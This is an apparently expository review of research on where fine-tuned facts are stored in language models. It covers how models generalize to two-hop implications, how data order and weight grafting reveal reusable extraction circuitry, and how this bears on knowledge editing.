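The same range of settings gave weaker and less stable results in Llama 3-8b, Gemma 2-9b and Qwen 2-7b. Ordinary fine-tuning may leave a poorer copy of the fact in these models' late layers too, which would explain their poorer performance on the second-hop implications. However, Feng and colleagues present score maps and layer experiments only for OLMo, and they do not establish why the other models are worse at this kind of inference. It is fairly well established that two-hop generalization occurs in four model families,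 but the evidence for the division between early and late layers comes from one checkpoint of one model.

### Swapping weights one token at a time

In *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction*, Nief, Richardson and colleagues (2025) located fine-tuned facts in four other models without using gradient estimates. A later version, *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations.

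Their method processes a prompt one token at a time. For each token, the researchers load the fine-tuned weights into the components they choose for that token and leave the pretrained weights in the rest. They run the token through all the layers, then restore the pretrained weights before the next token. The model caches each token's keys and values, the vectors through which later tokens attend to it. The last token can therefore use information that the fine-tuned weights added at an actor's name, even if the model processes the last token with only pretrained weights.

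This is the same swap that defines the informative score, W_C ← W_C′, except that it is exact and can involve many components at once. It also avoids a problem with activation patching, which replaces a vector in the residual stream and so deletes everything earlier layers added to it. Swapping a component's weights changes only what that component adds.

The facts in these experiments are about which actors appear together in a film. Nief and colleagues generated three datasets of 1,000 films each. One has invented films with real actors, one has invented films with invented actors, and one has real films with shuffled casts. The researchers wrote each fact into five short articles and five shorter texts, two of them in question-and-answer form, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, Pythia 2.8B, Gemma 1.1 2B and Llama 3.2 1B on this material. These models have 1.2 to 2.8 billion weights and 16 to 48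 layers.

A typical test prompt is "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with". An answer counts as correct if the first token of the co-star's name is among the five most probable next tokens. In one respect this is stricter than a mean rank among 20 candidates, because the token is ranked against the model's whole vocabulary. But a name can count as correct without being the most probable. In one Gemma example, the right name, Elizabeth, came fourth with a probability of 4%, behind Julie at almost 50%.

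In all four models, using fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Using them everywhere else gave an accuracy near zero. Nief and colleagues call the contribution at the name "enrichment", because the model adds the new fact to the residual stream as soon as it processes the name. They call the contribution at the last token "recall", because the model retrieves the fact just before answering.

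Either pathway can sometimes work alone. In Gemma, recall alone reached 53% accuracy, compared with 100% for the fully fine-tuned model. Enrichment alone reached 28% in GPT-2 XL. Recall was much stronger in Gemma and Llama than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia, where tokens between the name and the end of the prompt also seem to contribute. The pattern was similar in all three datasets, even when the new facts contradicted what the model had learned about real films.

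The last token of the first test prompt, "with", is also part of the phrase that describes the relation. To separate the two, Nief and colleagues used a question that ends with "An actor named", and the last token had the same role there.

They then used the reversal curse to test which components at the last token store the fact. They trained one model on both orders of each pair of actors and another on one order only. Both models had learned this type of sentence, but only the first had learned the answers in the reverse order. The researchers then swapped weights from the first model into the second at the last token. In Gemma and Llama, swapping the MLPs and the attention output matrices in the last quarter of the layers restored most of the accuracy. The output matrix turns what the attention heads have collected into the vector they add to the residual stream. Swapping only the MLPs,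 without this matrix, lowered accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama. These results, from a different method and different models, support Feng and colleagues' finding that late attention heads store part of a new fact.

In another experiment, the researchers inserted weights from two fine-tuned models into a pretrained one. The first model had learned about other actors, and the second had learned the tested facts. At the name token, they used only attention weights from the first model, so the right co-star could not come from there. At the last token, they combined the first model's attention weights with the second model's output matrices and MLPs, in the later half of the layers. Accuracy was 63% in Gemma and 34% in Llama. The late components at the last token can therefore supply a new fact even when the name token has no information about it.

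The two places match the two groups in the OLMo maps. According to Feng and colleagues, a first-hop implication depends on enrichment and a second-hop implication depends on recall. In the recall pathway, late layers look up the new fact from a vector that the pretrained weights computed at earlier tokens. A model must do something similar to retrieve the new mayor after inferring London from Tower Bridge. But Nief and colleagues asked only direct questions, so they did not test whether fine-tuned weights at the name support one kind of implication and those at the last token support the other.

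The studies differ somewhat on how much the late copy contains. In OLMo, keeping the changes in only the last 8 layers, at every token, gave poor recall of where people live. In Gemma, swapping all layers at only the last token was enough for half of the facts. The comparison is loose because the experiments changed different parts of the model. The training also differed, with Nief and colleagues using ten wordings per fact and a higher learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁵. With a rate ten times lower, no weight decay and some ordinary text mixed in, each pathway alone was weaker, so the strength of the two copies depends at least partly on how the model is trained.

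### How the training text affects where a fact goes

The wording of the training text also matters. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) taught models invented facts, such as that the capital of Andoria is Copperton and that Copperton is famous for its lion. One version of the training text stated each fact plainly in ten wordings, and the other only implied it. For example, a passage in the second version might give each of several cities a colour and then mention the colour of the country's capital.

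Llama 3 8B answered all the direct questions correctly after fine-tuning on either the plain statements or the indirect text. On multiple-choice questions, it scored 58.2% after the plain statements and 98.8% after the indirect text. On two-step questions in which both steps were new, it scored 38.8% and 92.5%, respectively.

After training on plain statements, the model gave the right city about the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after the same words without "not". Zhang, Li and Wu interpret this as a sign that the model had learned only which words occur together, which is enough to answer direct questions but of little use for reasoning.

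They then reset the fine-tuned layers one after another, once from the bottom up and once from the top down. Performance on the multiple-choice questions always depended on the lowest third of the layers. Performance on the direct questions depended on the lowest third after fine-tuning on the indirect text, but on the middle layers after fine-tuning on the plain statements. They concluded that only the lowest third stores facts in a form that the model can reason from.

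This fits the first-hop results in OLMo and suggests that a block of 24 layers is too coarse. Perhaps only the lower part of that block supports first-hop implications, while the rest mainly helps the model repeat the fact. The second-hop results, however, conflict with the broader conclusion. Answering a question about the mayor of the city with Tower Bridge requires reasoning, and in OLMo it depends on the last 8 layers. The results may differ because the multiple-choice questions name the city, which lets the model look up the fact at that token in an early layer, while second-hop questions don't name it.

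Zhang, Li and Wu also found that resetting some of the weights to erase the word associations helped models learn more usable facts from plain statements. The improvement from 1.80 to 0.50 in OLMo may be a related effect. In both cases, one part of the network can quickly learn to predict the answer, which reduces the pressure on other parts to learn it in a more useful way.

### Whether editing a fact requires knowing where it is

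These results bear on a dispute about knowledge editing, the practice of changing a fact in a model by directly altering selected weights. According to Feng and colleagues, Meng and colleagues (2022) suggested that a model stores facts in a specific set of components, and Hase and colleagues (2023) replied that this location does not matter for editing because an editor can change a fact at any point in the model.

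The freezing experiment supports Hase and colleagues on direct recall, because OLMo learned every fact perfectly with either block of layers frozen. But a model's ability to repeat a fact does not reliably show what else it can do with the fact. Feng and colleagues conclude that editors should change a fact at every point in the model so that it generalises better.

They did not test this advice with an editing method, but *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did, using ROME (Meng and colleagues) in GPT-J. ROME takes the vector that represents the subject inside one MLP and changes the MLP's weights so that this vector produces the new answer. Like the product a·bᵀ in the simplified training step, the change mainly affects inputs that resemble the original one.

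He and colleagues used 240 two-step questions in which the edited fact was the first step and 359 in which it was the second. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, along with the percentage for a reworded direct question about the edited fact:

| Edited layers | First step edited: direct | First step edited: two-step | Second step edited: direct | Second step edited: two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
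| 5 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 79.7 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 89.6 | 22.5 | 72.1 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 52.6 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 28.1 | 10.0 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 97.5 | 23.3 | 91.6 | 39.8 |

As in OLMo, early changes work better for the first step and late changes for the second. Part of the fall from 28.3% to 3.3% occurs because edits in late layers often fail even when the question merely rewords the fact. The rise from 3.9% to 10.0% is stronger evidence for this pattern, because it occurs even though the model gets much worse at recalling the edited fact. Two-step accuracy for second-step edits, divided by accuracy on direct questions, rises from about 5% at layer 5 to about 36% at layer 20.

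Editing six layers at once instead of only layer 5 raised average two-step accuracy from 16.1% to 31.6%. All of the gain came from second-step edits. But on a separate test, the share of related facts preserved after an edit fell from 76.3% to 17.0%, and the model's text became much more repetitive.

The gain is also probably smaller than it looks. If an edit moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain, "Spain" is also the right answer to "In which country is the world's tallest building?" He and colleagues found that edited models tend to give the new answer whatever the question is, so some of the 39.8% may reflect this habit. The habit would not improve a mean rank taken over a whole set of edits.

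Neither approach stores the right amount of the fact in each layer. When all of OLMo's layers train together, the late layers learn less than they could, as the improvement from 1.80 to 0.50 shows. He and colleagues avoid this by computing the edit for each layer separately and combining the edited layers, but the combined signal is so strong that it suppresses other information.

After an ordinary edit that changes the capital of Spain to Hartford, a model still answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of the country where Picasso held citizenship. Zhang, Li and colleagues therefore follow the usual edit of the shallow MLPs with an edit of the deeper ones, computed from a two-step prompt that leads to Spain without naming it. They report significantly better answers to multi-step questions. Their method depends on knowing which layers a model uses to look up a fact for each kind of question,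 so the choice of layer matters here even though editing almost any layer can change the direct answer.

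## How pretraining could build the circuitry, and why data order matters

For a model to reason from a new fact, gradient descent has to store the fact in a form that the model's existing circuitry can use. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt call this a coordination problem. In the early draft of their paper, *How do language models generalize to implications of facts they are trained on*, they asked whether the match between the stored form and the circuitry is just a coincidence.

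They answer that gradient descent can store facts in more or less any form during pretraining, because the circuitry that reads them develops later and can adjust to that form.

This can help with John Doe only if fine-tuning stores his city in the same form that pretraining used for other people's cities. Feng and colleagues do not argue for this separately, but the simplified training step from earlier, which adds a·bᵀ to a component's weights, makes it plausible. The input b differs from person to person. The direction a, in which training pushes the output, depends on how the later layers turn a vector into the word "Tokyo", and those layers are the same for everyone. So two people who live in Tokyo should get similar values of a, and circuitry that can read a for one should be able to read it for the other.

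### Memorizing the answer or extracting the fact

Suppose that partway through pretraining, a model has learned that Grace Miller lives in Tokyo. It then trains on a sentence saying that people in Grace Miller's city speak Japanese. Gradient descent can make "Japanese" more probable in two ways. It can strengthen a direct association between Grace Miller and "Japanese", which amounts to memorizing the implication, or it can strengthen a path that converts the stored information about Tokyo into "Japanese".

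A memorized answer helps only with questions about Grace Miller, but the path through Tokyo also works for anyone else whose city the model has stored in the same form, including people it learns about later.

If the sentence about Grace Miller's language comes before the one about her city, the model has no stored city to extract, so it can only memorize her language. Training on "Grace Miller lives in Tokyo" afterwards makes "Tokyo" more probable after that prompt, but doesn't connect Tokyo with Japanese. Feng and colleagues therefore hypothesize that extractive structures form when a model trains on the implications of facts it has already learned.

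A small extension of the chain of multiplications shows why the order should matter. (It is only an illustration and does not come from the paper.) Let w be the stored fact about where a person lives, d the conversion of Tokyo into Japanese, and m a memorized answer for that person. The output for the question about language is

R = d·w + m,

and training on the implication tries to bring R to 1 by reducing the loss ½(1 − R)². Gradient descent then pushes d in proportion to (1 − R)·w and m in proportion to (1 − R). Both start at 0.

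When the model learns the implication before the fact, w is still 0, so training doesn't change d. Only m changes, rising to 1. Learning the fact later raises w to 1 but leaves d unchanged.

When the fact comes first, w is already 1, and both d and m receive a push. If four people live in Tokyo, all four of their implications push the same d, whereas each person has a separate m. So d grows four times as fast as any m, and training stops when d = 0.8 and m = 0.2. (This holds w fixed at 1.) For a new person, the model has a stored city but no memorized answer, so R is simply d:

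| Order | d | m | R for a new person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact, then implication | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Implication, then fact | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With k people per city, d ends at k/(k + 1). The exact split depends on the optimiser, and Adam would give a different one. But with any optimiser, the gradient with respect to d is 0 whenever w is 0.

In both orders the model ends up with R = 1 for everyone in the training data, so we can't tell from its training loss which route it took. Feng and colleagues see this as a departure from the usual statistical view of training, in which the optimiser selects a model from a family by how well it fits the data. Under their hypothesis, what a model learns from a sentence depends on what it already knows when it trains on that sentence.

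### Why shuffled text is enough

Nobody sorts pretraining text so that facts come before their implications, but the hypothesis doesn't require sorting, because shuffling puts many facts first by chance.

If a fact and its implication each appear once, in random order, the implication comes second half of the time. Those pairs can help build the circuitry, which also works for the other pairs. If the model trains on the same text again, every implication in the second pass follows its fact, since the model saw all the facts in the first pass.

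Many facts also appear more than once within a single pass. If a fact appears n times and its implication once, all in random order, the implication follows at least one mention of the fact with probability n/(n + 1), which is 90% for nine mentions. But if the model needs k mentions to store the fact, the probability that the implication appears after the fact is stored falls to (n − k + 1)/(n + 1). This is 50% for nine mentions if the model needs five. So on this account, well-known facts should contribute more to the circuitry than obscure ones, even though the model can later use the circuitry for obscure facts.

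Only a very unusual ordering, with all the implications before all the facts, would remove the signal completely.

### An experiment with invented relations

Ideally, one would test this by pretraining large models from scratch on reordered text. Feng and colleagues instead used what they call continued pretraining, which takes less compute. They trained the same OLMo checkpoint as before on a new kind of implication, to simulate what would have happened if the pretraining data had contained it.

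They assigned one of 20 animals at random to each of the 20 cities from their other test sets, for example the tiger to Tokyo. They then invented two relations. "Dax" links a person to a city, and "wug" links the person to that city's animal, so "John Doe dax Tokyo" implies "John Doe wug the tiger". (This is the wording in the body of the paper. The template in its appendix has "zong" instead of "wug", and the implication reads "John Doe zong is the tiger".)

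A made-up relation is useful because OLMo cannot have learned it in pretraining. No training sentence states which animal belongs to which city, so the model can connect Tokyo with tigers only through people for whom it learns both the city and the animal.

The data have 100 names. For 80 of them, the model trains on both a fact and its implication, so each city has four people on average. The other 20 are for the test, with one person for each city. Feng and colleagues compared three orders:

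| Order | Continued pretraining | Fine-tuning before the test |
|---|---|---|
| Facts-first | 80 facts, then 80 implications | 20 facts about new people |
| Implications-first | 80 implications, then 80 facts | 20 facts about new people |
| Joint | All 160 shuffled together | 20 facts about new people |

In every order, the model saw each document 8 times. For facts-first, this meant 8 epochs on the facts followed by 8 on the implications. Feng and colleagues reset the optimiser between these phases, because Adam keeps running averages of past gradients that would otherwise carry over. In the joint order, they reshuffled the documents after every epoch. On average, the model had therefore already seen the relevant fact for 7.5 of the 8 times it saw an implication.

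After this phase, the model trains on sentences such as "Clara Cooper dax Tokyo" and is tested on completing "Clara Cooper zong is the". It never trains on an implication about any of the 20 new people. The score is again the mean rank, here among the 20 animals, so guessing gives 9.5.

All 20 surnames in the new names also occur in the training names. Clara Cooper, for example, shares hers with Lily Cooper and Molly Cooper. This shouldn't favour any of the three orders, and since names are paired with animals at random, an animal associated with another Cooper is unlikely to be the right one for Clara.

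### What the three orders produced

OLMo learned the 80 training facts and their 80 implications in all three orders. When the three models then learned where the new people belonged, the facts-first and joint models could infer the animals much better than the implications-first model. Feng and colleagues report these results as curves of mean rank over training, without a table of numbers.

The three models had trained on the same sentences the same number of times and could all complete them. Their performance on the training data alone gave no reason to expect such different results on new people.

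Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same range of learning rates, epochs and random seeds as in their two-step tests. The implications-first order led to worse generalization than the other two orders in most settings, although the amount of generalization varied greatly with the learning rate and the number of epochs.

They ran the same combinations on Llama 3-8b, Gemma 2-9b and Qwen 2-7b. The effect is weaker in these models and more sensitive to the settings. Facts-first generalizes either better than implications-first or about equally well, and in some settings both orders show similar, clearly non-trivial generalization.

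The hypothesis can explain why data order has little effect when models generalize in neither order, because a model may memorize the implications even when it already knows the facts. Cases where models generalize equally well in both orders are harder to explain. According to the hypothesis, models trained on the implications first had no opportunity to build the circuitry, so they must have learned to generalize in another way.

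### Generalization that the hypothesis does not predict

The same problem appears in OLMo on a smaller scale. As the implications-first model learns the facts about new people, its mean rank on their implications falls somewhat. Feng and colleagues conclude that another, unknown mechanism contributes to out-of-context reasoning.

In the early draft, Feng and colleagues wrote that the model could generalize only when the facts came before the implications or were mixed in with them. The evidence supports the weaker claim in the published results section, that the model generalizes significantly more with these orders. The abstract still uses the word "only" in its statement of the prediction.

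A general preference for certain animals cannot explain the remaining generalization, since it would leave the mean rank at 9.5. The model must somehow connect particular new people with the right animals.

The experiment's design suggests a possibility that Feng and colleagues do not discuss. Cities and animals are paired one to one, so the facts follow from the implications, just as the implications follow from the facts. In the implications-first order, the model first learns that Grace Miller goes with the tiger, perhaps by adding information about tigers to the residual stream at "Miller". Tokens can only use information from earlier positions, so this information would be there whether the next word is "zong" or "dax". When the model later has to learn "Grace Miller dax Tokyo", it could use that information and learn 20 links from animals to cities instead of 80 links from people to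 cities.

The implications-first model would then have built circuitry too, but in the wrong direction, from tiger to Tokyo. Fine-tuning on "Clara Cooper dax Tokyo" could still make some use of it by adding information about tigers at "Cooper", which the existing link would use to make "Tokyo" more probable. When the test prompt contains "zong" instead of "dax", the same information would make "tiger" more probable.

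In this case the writing would have adapted to the reading, the reverse of the main hypothesis. The effect would probably be small, since fine-tuning can also link Clara Cooper to Tokyo directly. Nobody appears to have tested this idea, and there may be a simpler explanation. One could test it by checking whether the vector at "Cooper" contains information about tigers after fine-tuning, and whether the generalization disappears when several animals share a city or several cities share an animal.

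### Other differences between the orders

The comparison has a weakness even within OLMo, because the two orders also differ in what the model trained on last. The facts-first model finishes continued pretraining with sentences containing "zong", the relation that appears in the test. The implications-first model finishes with facts and doesn't see "zong" during that phase, which takes about 80 weight updates at a batch size of 8. It might do worse on the test simply because it has partly forgotten how to complete such sentences.

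The training curves rule out the most obvious form of this objection. At the end of continued pretraining, the implications-first model still ranks the right animals highly for the 80 training names, so it has not forgotten the relation or the answers. The facts-first model also did not forget its facts while learning the implications.

But the curves cannot rule out that a model keeps its memorized answers while losing some circuitry that would have helped with new names, because performance on the training names does not depend on that circuitry. The joint order doesn't rule this out either, since that model also practises "zong" until the end. A better control would train the facts-first model on another 80 "dax" facts about unrelated people before the test, so that both models had gone equally long without seeing "zong". If the facts-first model still did much better, recency could not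 be the reason.

There is some indirect evidence against recency as the main cause. Feng and colleagues also moved the weight change from the implication phase into a model that had learned different facts, and that model then output animals that matched those facts. We would expect this if training on implications after facts builds reusable circuitry.

### How far the experiment resembles pretraining

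OLMo had nearly finished pretraining when this experiment began. It could already recognize two-word names, associate people with cities and answer two-step questions about them. To generalize to new people, it mainly had to learn which animal goes with each city and to use that knowledge when a prompt contains "zong". The experiment therefore shows how a model can add a new conversion to existing circuitry, but not how such circuitry first develops in a model that starts from random weights, which could happen differently.

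The test also uses the same 20 cities as the training data, so a model that has learned 20 separate links from cities to animals can get every answer right. It does not need to have learned a general rule that a person always goes with the animal of their city, which would also apply to a 21st city whose animal it learned separately.

This experiment deliberately excludes statements such as "Tokyo's animal is the tiger", but real text contains many direct statements that people in Tokyo speak Japanese. A pretrained model may learn to convert Tokyo into Japanese largely from such statements, without needing implications about individual people. What it learned would also apply when it infers Tokyo from a person's name, if the vector that the name produces is similar enough to the vector for the word "Tokyo". However, the GPT-J experiments found that models look up a fact in deeper layers when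 they have to infer the subject than when the question names it. Direct statements might train only the shallower lookup, in which case the model would still need implications to train the deeper one.

Finally, each relation has a single wording. Learning to extract facts could be much harder when the training text states them in many ways. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) mathematically analyzes a related problem, in which a very simple transformer first stores facts and then learns in fine-tuning to answer questions about some of them. The model can answer questions about the rest if fine-tuning covers enough of the relation templates through which it stored the facts. The error then becomes exponentially small. If fine-tuning covers too few templates, the model can fail to answer questions about facts that are still stored in its weights.

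Coverage is trivial with one template for each relation, which may partly explain why 80 people are enough in OLMo. The theorem applies to one-layer networks and questions about the stored facts themselves, so we can't use it to work out how many implications a model like OLMo would need. But it suggests that the number should grow with the variety of the text.

### When knowing the fact first is not enough

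*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) comes closer to real pretraining in several of these respects. Mehri and Schütze built new relations on facts that models had learned in ordinary pretraining. For instance, they assigned each continent a random animal, so that Paris goes with the crab because it is in Europe. They fine-tuned the model on the animals for some places and tested it on others, such as Munich. The training sentences described emblems in a fictional novel and never mentioned continents. They used four wordings for training and a fifth for the test.

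In this report's terms, this is a facts-first experiment. The model has already learned that Munich is in Europe, and it trains on implications of similar facts about other places. If learning the facts first were enough for the circuitry to form, a model should generalize well whenever it can recall the underlying facts.

Mehri and Schütze tested 70 relations in 11 models with 2 to 27 billion weights. Every model learned the animals for its training subjects perfectly, but how well it generalized to other subjects varied greatly across relations. Recall of the original facts predicted generalization only moderately well, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74, depending on the model.

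A better predictor of generalization was how accurately a simple classifier could read the original answer from the pretrained model's vectors. For each relation, Mehri and Schütze took the vector at the last token of each subject, such as "Paris", and reduced it to 16 dimensions. They trained a linear classifier to predict the answer, here the continent, from these vectors and tested it on subjects it had not seen. They then subtracted the accuracy of always giving the most frequent answer. The resulting score correlated with generalization at 0.87 to 0.92, and still at 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for recall, the numbers of subjects and answers, and how often the subjects occur in a large text corpus.

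The models' mistakes fit the same explanation. If the zebra belongs to Asia and a model gives Munich the zebra, it has in effect placed Munich in Asia. In 21.5% of all errors, the answer implied in this way was among the classifier's top three, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers. For the pretrained model's own top three, the figures were 11.5% and 7.3%. So fine-tuning seems to build on the information that the classifier reads from the subject's vector, even when this information is wrong.

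This suggests amending the hypothesis. A model may learn to extract a fact only if it stores the fact in a form that later layers can easily use, and being able to state the fact is weaker evidence of this than it seems. If the information is hard to read from the subject's vector, memorizing the implication may be an easier way to reduce the loss. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) had already reported an extreme case in *Physics of Language Models*. Their models memorized invented biographies almost perfectly but could not answer questions about people left out of fine-tuning unless the pretraining data had been varied.

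Mehri and Schütze did not alter how readable a relation was, so their evidence is correlational. They also never trained a model on the animals before it knew the continents, and the places in their test were already familiar from pretraining. Their experiment therefore does not test whether the reverse order would be worse, or whether the new circuitry could read a fact that the model learned only afterwards. The "dax" experiment tests both, but with far less varied data. Nobody has yet varied the order for relations that differ in how easily a model's later layers can read them.

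## Transplanting the learned circuitry into another model

In the facts-first order, OLMo learns which city each person belongs to in the first phase of continued pretraining and which animal in the second. If the second phase builds circuitry that reads stored facts, its weight change should also work in a copy of the model that has learned different facts. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding the weight change to such a copy, a procedure they call weight grafting. (*Dynamic Weight Grafting* describes a different method, which swaps in fine-tuned weights at chosen tokens.)

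### Five steps, followed for one person

Suppose the original data place Grace Miller in Tokyo, whose animal is the tiger. Feng and colleagues made a second, counterfactual version of the data by giving the same 80 people new cities at random. Suppose Grace Miller moves to Nairobi, whose animal is the penguin. The procedure is then:

1. Train OLMo on the 80 original facts, including "Grace Miller dax Tokyo". This gives the weights W_F.
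2. Continue training on the 80 original implications, including "Grace Miller zong is the tiger". This gives W_F,Impl.
3. Subtract one from the other to get the weight change of the second phase, W_F,Impl − W_F.
4. Go back to the pretrained model and train a fresh copy on the counterfactual facts, including "Grace Miller dax Nairobi". This gives W_F′.
5. Add the weight change from step 3 to this copy:

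W_graft = W_F′ + W_F,Impl − W_F

The grafted model gets no further training after the addition, and none of the training data link Grace Miller to the penguin. If the second phase only memorized her animal, the grafted model should answer "tiger". If it built a path from stored cities to animals, the grafted model should answer "penguin", because other people in the original data belong to Nairobi and that city's animal could be learned from them in the second phase.

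In the model from step 2, both routes lead to "tiger". Only after the graft do they give different answers.

The same formula can be written as W_F,Impl + (W_F′ − W_F). In this form, the graft takes a model that has finished both phases and replaces its original facts with new ones. The new facts come from a copy in which they were useful only for completing "dax" sentences, so the graft also tests whether plain fine-tuning stores a fact in a form that circuitry learned in another copy can use.

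### A control without the facts

A weight change from training on "zong" sentences might help for reasons unrelated to stored facts. For instance, it teaches the model that an animal comes next. Feng and colleagues therefore made a control graft from a model that trained on the original implications alone, starting from the pretrained weights W:

W_control = W_F′ + W_Impl − W

Both grafts come from training on the same 80 sentences, but in only one case did the model already know the facts. If Feng and colleagues' hypothesis is right, a model without the facts can only memorize, so the control should give "tiger".

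These are the mean ranks in OLMo (chance is 9.5):

| Weights | Counterfactual implications ("penguin") | Original implications ("tiger") | Counterfactual facts ("Nairobi") |
|---|---|---|---|
| W_F′, no graft | 9.13 | 8.55 | 0.00 |
| W_graft | 1.13 | 3.30 | 0.10 |
| W_control | 8.38 | 0.43 | 0.32 |

The graft moves the score on counterfactual implications from chance to 1.13, and the model still recalls the new cities almost perfectly. With the control, the score is 8.38. Independent guesses for 80 people would scatter around 9.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.65, so 8.38 is hard to distinguish from guessing.

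Strongly memorized answers cannot explain the control's failure. If the control had also learned to extract cities but always ranked "tiger" above "penguin", the right counterfactual answer would still come second, and its mean rank would be near 1.

The control also helps answer the objection that the implications-first model in the data-order experiment might have done worse because it had gone longer without seeing "zong". In the transplant, the researchers combined the weights by addition, with no training after either graft's "zong" sentences, and the control still failed. Lack of recent practice is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference between the orders.

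### Memorized answers come across too

The graft also lowers the figure for the original implications from 8.55 to 3.30. Feng and colleagues conclude that a model trained on implications partly memorizes them while learning to extract the facts.

The small model from the previous section gives the same mixture, since the facts-first order ended with d = 0.8 for the conversion and m = 0.2 for the memorized answer. Transplanting both into a model that has Grace Miller in Nairobi gives "penguin" 0.8 through the stored city and "tiger" 0.2 from memory. Training on the implications alone gave d = 0 and m = 1, so the control transplant gives 1 to "tiger" and 0 to "penguin".

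"Tiger" could also come across if the second phase strengthened the original fact that Grace Miller belongs to Tokyo and the graft carried this fact over along with the circuitry. Feng and colleagues' additional runs make this unlikely as the main route. At the main learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, the original cities have a mean rank over five runs of 9.1 before the graft and 8.4 after it. If the graft had restored Tokyo as a strong second choice behind Nairobi, that rank would be close to 1. At a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, however, the rank improves more, from 8.4 to 6.5 after 16 epochs, so the graft probably carries over some of the old facts at that rate.

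### Sixteen settings in each of four models

The table above seems to show a single run. Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same 16 combinations of learning rate and epochs as in their other tests, again with five random seeds each. At what appears to be the table's setting, 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 8 epochs, the average for the counterfactual implications is 1.7, compared with 1.13 in the table.

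The learning rate matters a great deal. With 8 epochs, OLMo's averages after the graft are:

| Learning rate | Counterfactual implications | Original implications |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.2 | 1.3 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.6 | 5.0 |

The graft favours the counterfactual answers only at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. More training at the lowest rate hardly helps: 16 epochs at 1 × 10⁻⁶ still give 5.0, while 4 epochs at 3 × 10⁻⁶ give 2.4. So the balance between memorizing and extracting depends on the size of the training steps as well as the amount of training. Feng and colleagues don't explain why.

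They predicted that the grafted model would give the counterfactual implications instead of the original ones. In OLMo, the counterfactual implications have the better average rank in 5 of the 16 settings. Four of these are the runs at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, and the fifth is a near tie (4.4 against 4.7) at the highest learning rate. In Llama 3-8b, Gemma 2-9b and Qwen 2-7b, the original implications rank better in all 48 settings. The closest result is Llama at 1 × 10⁻⁵ and 16 epochs, where the average rank is 3.8 for the counterfactual implications and 3.2 for the original ones.

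For each model, this is the setting with the best counterfactual rank:

| Model | Learning rate, epochs | Graft: counterfactual | Graft: original | Control: counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7b | 3 × 10⁻⁶, 16 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 8.9 |
| Llama 3-8b | 1 × 10⁻⁵, 8 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 9.4 |
| Qwen 2-7b | 1 × 10⁻⁵, 8 | 4.6 | 2.9 | 9.2 |
| Gemma 2-9b | 1 × 10⁻⁵, 16 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 9.3 |

Feng and colleagues write that all the models can predict counterfactual implications with suitable settings, and that the other three seem to memorize more than OLMo. The first claim holds only on a lenient reading, because even the best of 16 attempts with Gemma gave a mean rank of 5.2, which puts the right animal in about sixth place out of 20.

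Still, comparing the two kinds of implication is a strict test, because a model can extract facts quite well and memorize even better. Comparing the graft with the control is a fairer test, since the control measures how far the counterfactual rank falls without extraction. The graft beats the control by at least two places in 15 of OLMo's 16 settings and in 26 of the other 48. At a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶, the Gemma and Qwen grafts do little or no better than their controls. Some runs at the highest rate are uninformative, because the model had not properly learned the new facts even before the graft.

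In OLMo, the weight change from the second phase contains circuitry that can read new facts, and at one learning rate this circuitry has a stronger effect than the memorized answers. In the other models, the weight change usually contains some of this circuitry, but memorized answers dominate.

### Which components the graft changes

If the hypothesis is correct, the graft should consist mainly of downstream components, which map a stored city to an animal. Feng and colleagues checked this with two of their scores.

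They started with the model that had learned the counterfactual facts and computed informative scores for the weight change that the graft adds. The reward was the model's success on the counterfactual implications, so high scores mark the components whose transplanted changes help produce answers like "penguin". Then they fine-tuned the grafted model on the 20 facts about new people and computed downstream scores, which mark the components that process the newly stored cities. If the graft carries the downstream circuitry, the same components should score highly both times.

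The two sets of scores agree only weakly. The squared correlation r² is 0.10 for MLPs and 0.07 for attention heads, so one score accounts for 10% or less of the variation in the other. Feng and colleagues report that both correlations are statistically significant and acknowledge that they are small. The correlations are far too small to show that the components the graft modifies "are exactly the downstream extractive structures", which is what their appendix sets out to show.

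Statistical significance adds little here. Even a short prompt has more than a hundred MLP components in OLMo, enough for a correlation of 0.2 (an r² of 0.04) to be significant. The components also affect one another, so they are not independent observations.

The scoring method alone might produce some correlation. Both linear estimates include the reward's sensitivity to a component's output, so a component that the answer is very sensitive to can score highly on both, whether or not the graft changed it in the relevant way.

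However, the hypothesis does not require the two scores to agree perfectly. A component that learned to recognize "zong" would have a high informative score, since the model needs it to name an animal at all. But learning a new person's city would not change the component's input, so its downstream score would be near 0. Errors in the gradient estimates would also weaken a real correlation. The result is compatible with the graft consisting largely of downstream components, but it can't establish that it does. Feng and colleagues don't report a more direct test, which would be to transplant only the weight change of the late layers and check whether the counterfactual answers survive.

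### What adding weight changes assumes

The formula subtracts a weight change from one model and adds it to another, which only makes sense if the same weight does much the same job in both. That should hold here, because both models are lightly trained copies of one checkpoint. The experiment gives no evidence that circuitry could be moved from Llama to OLMo, whose weights do not correspond.

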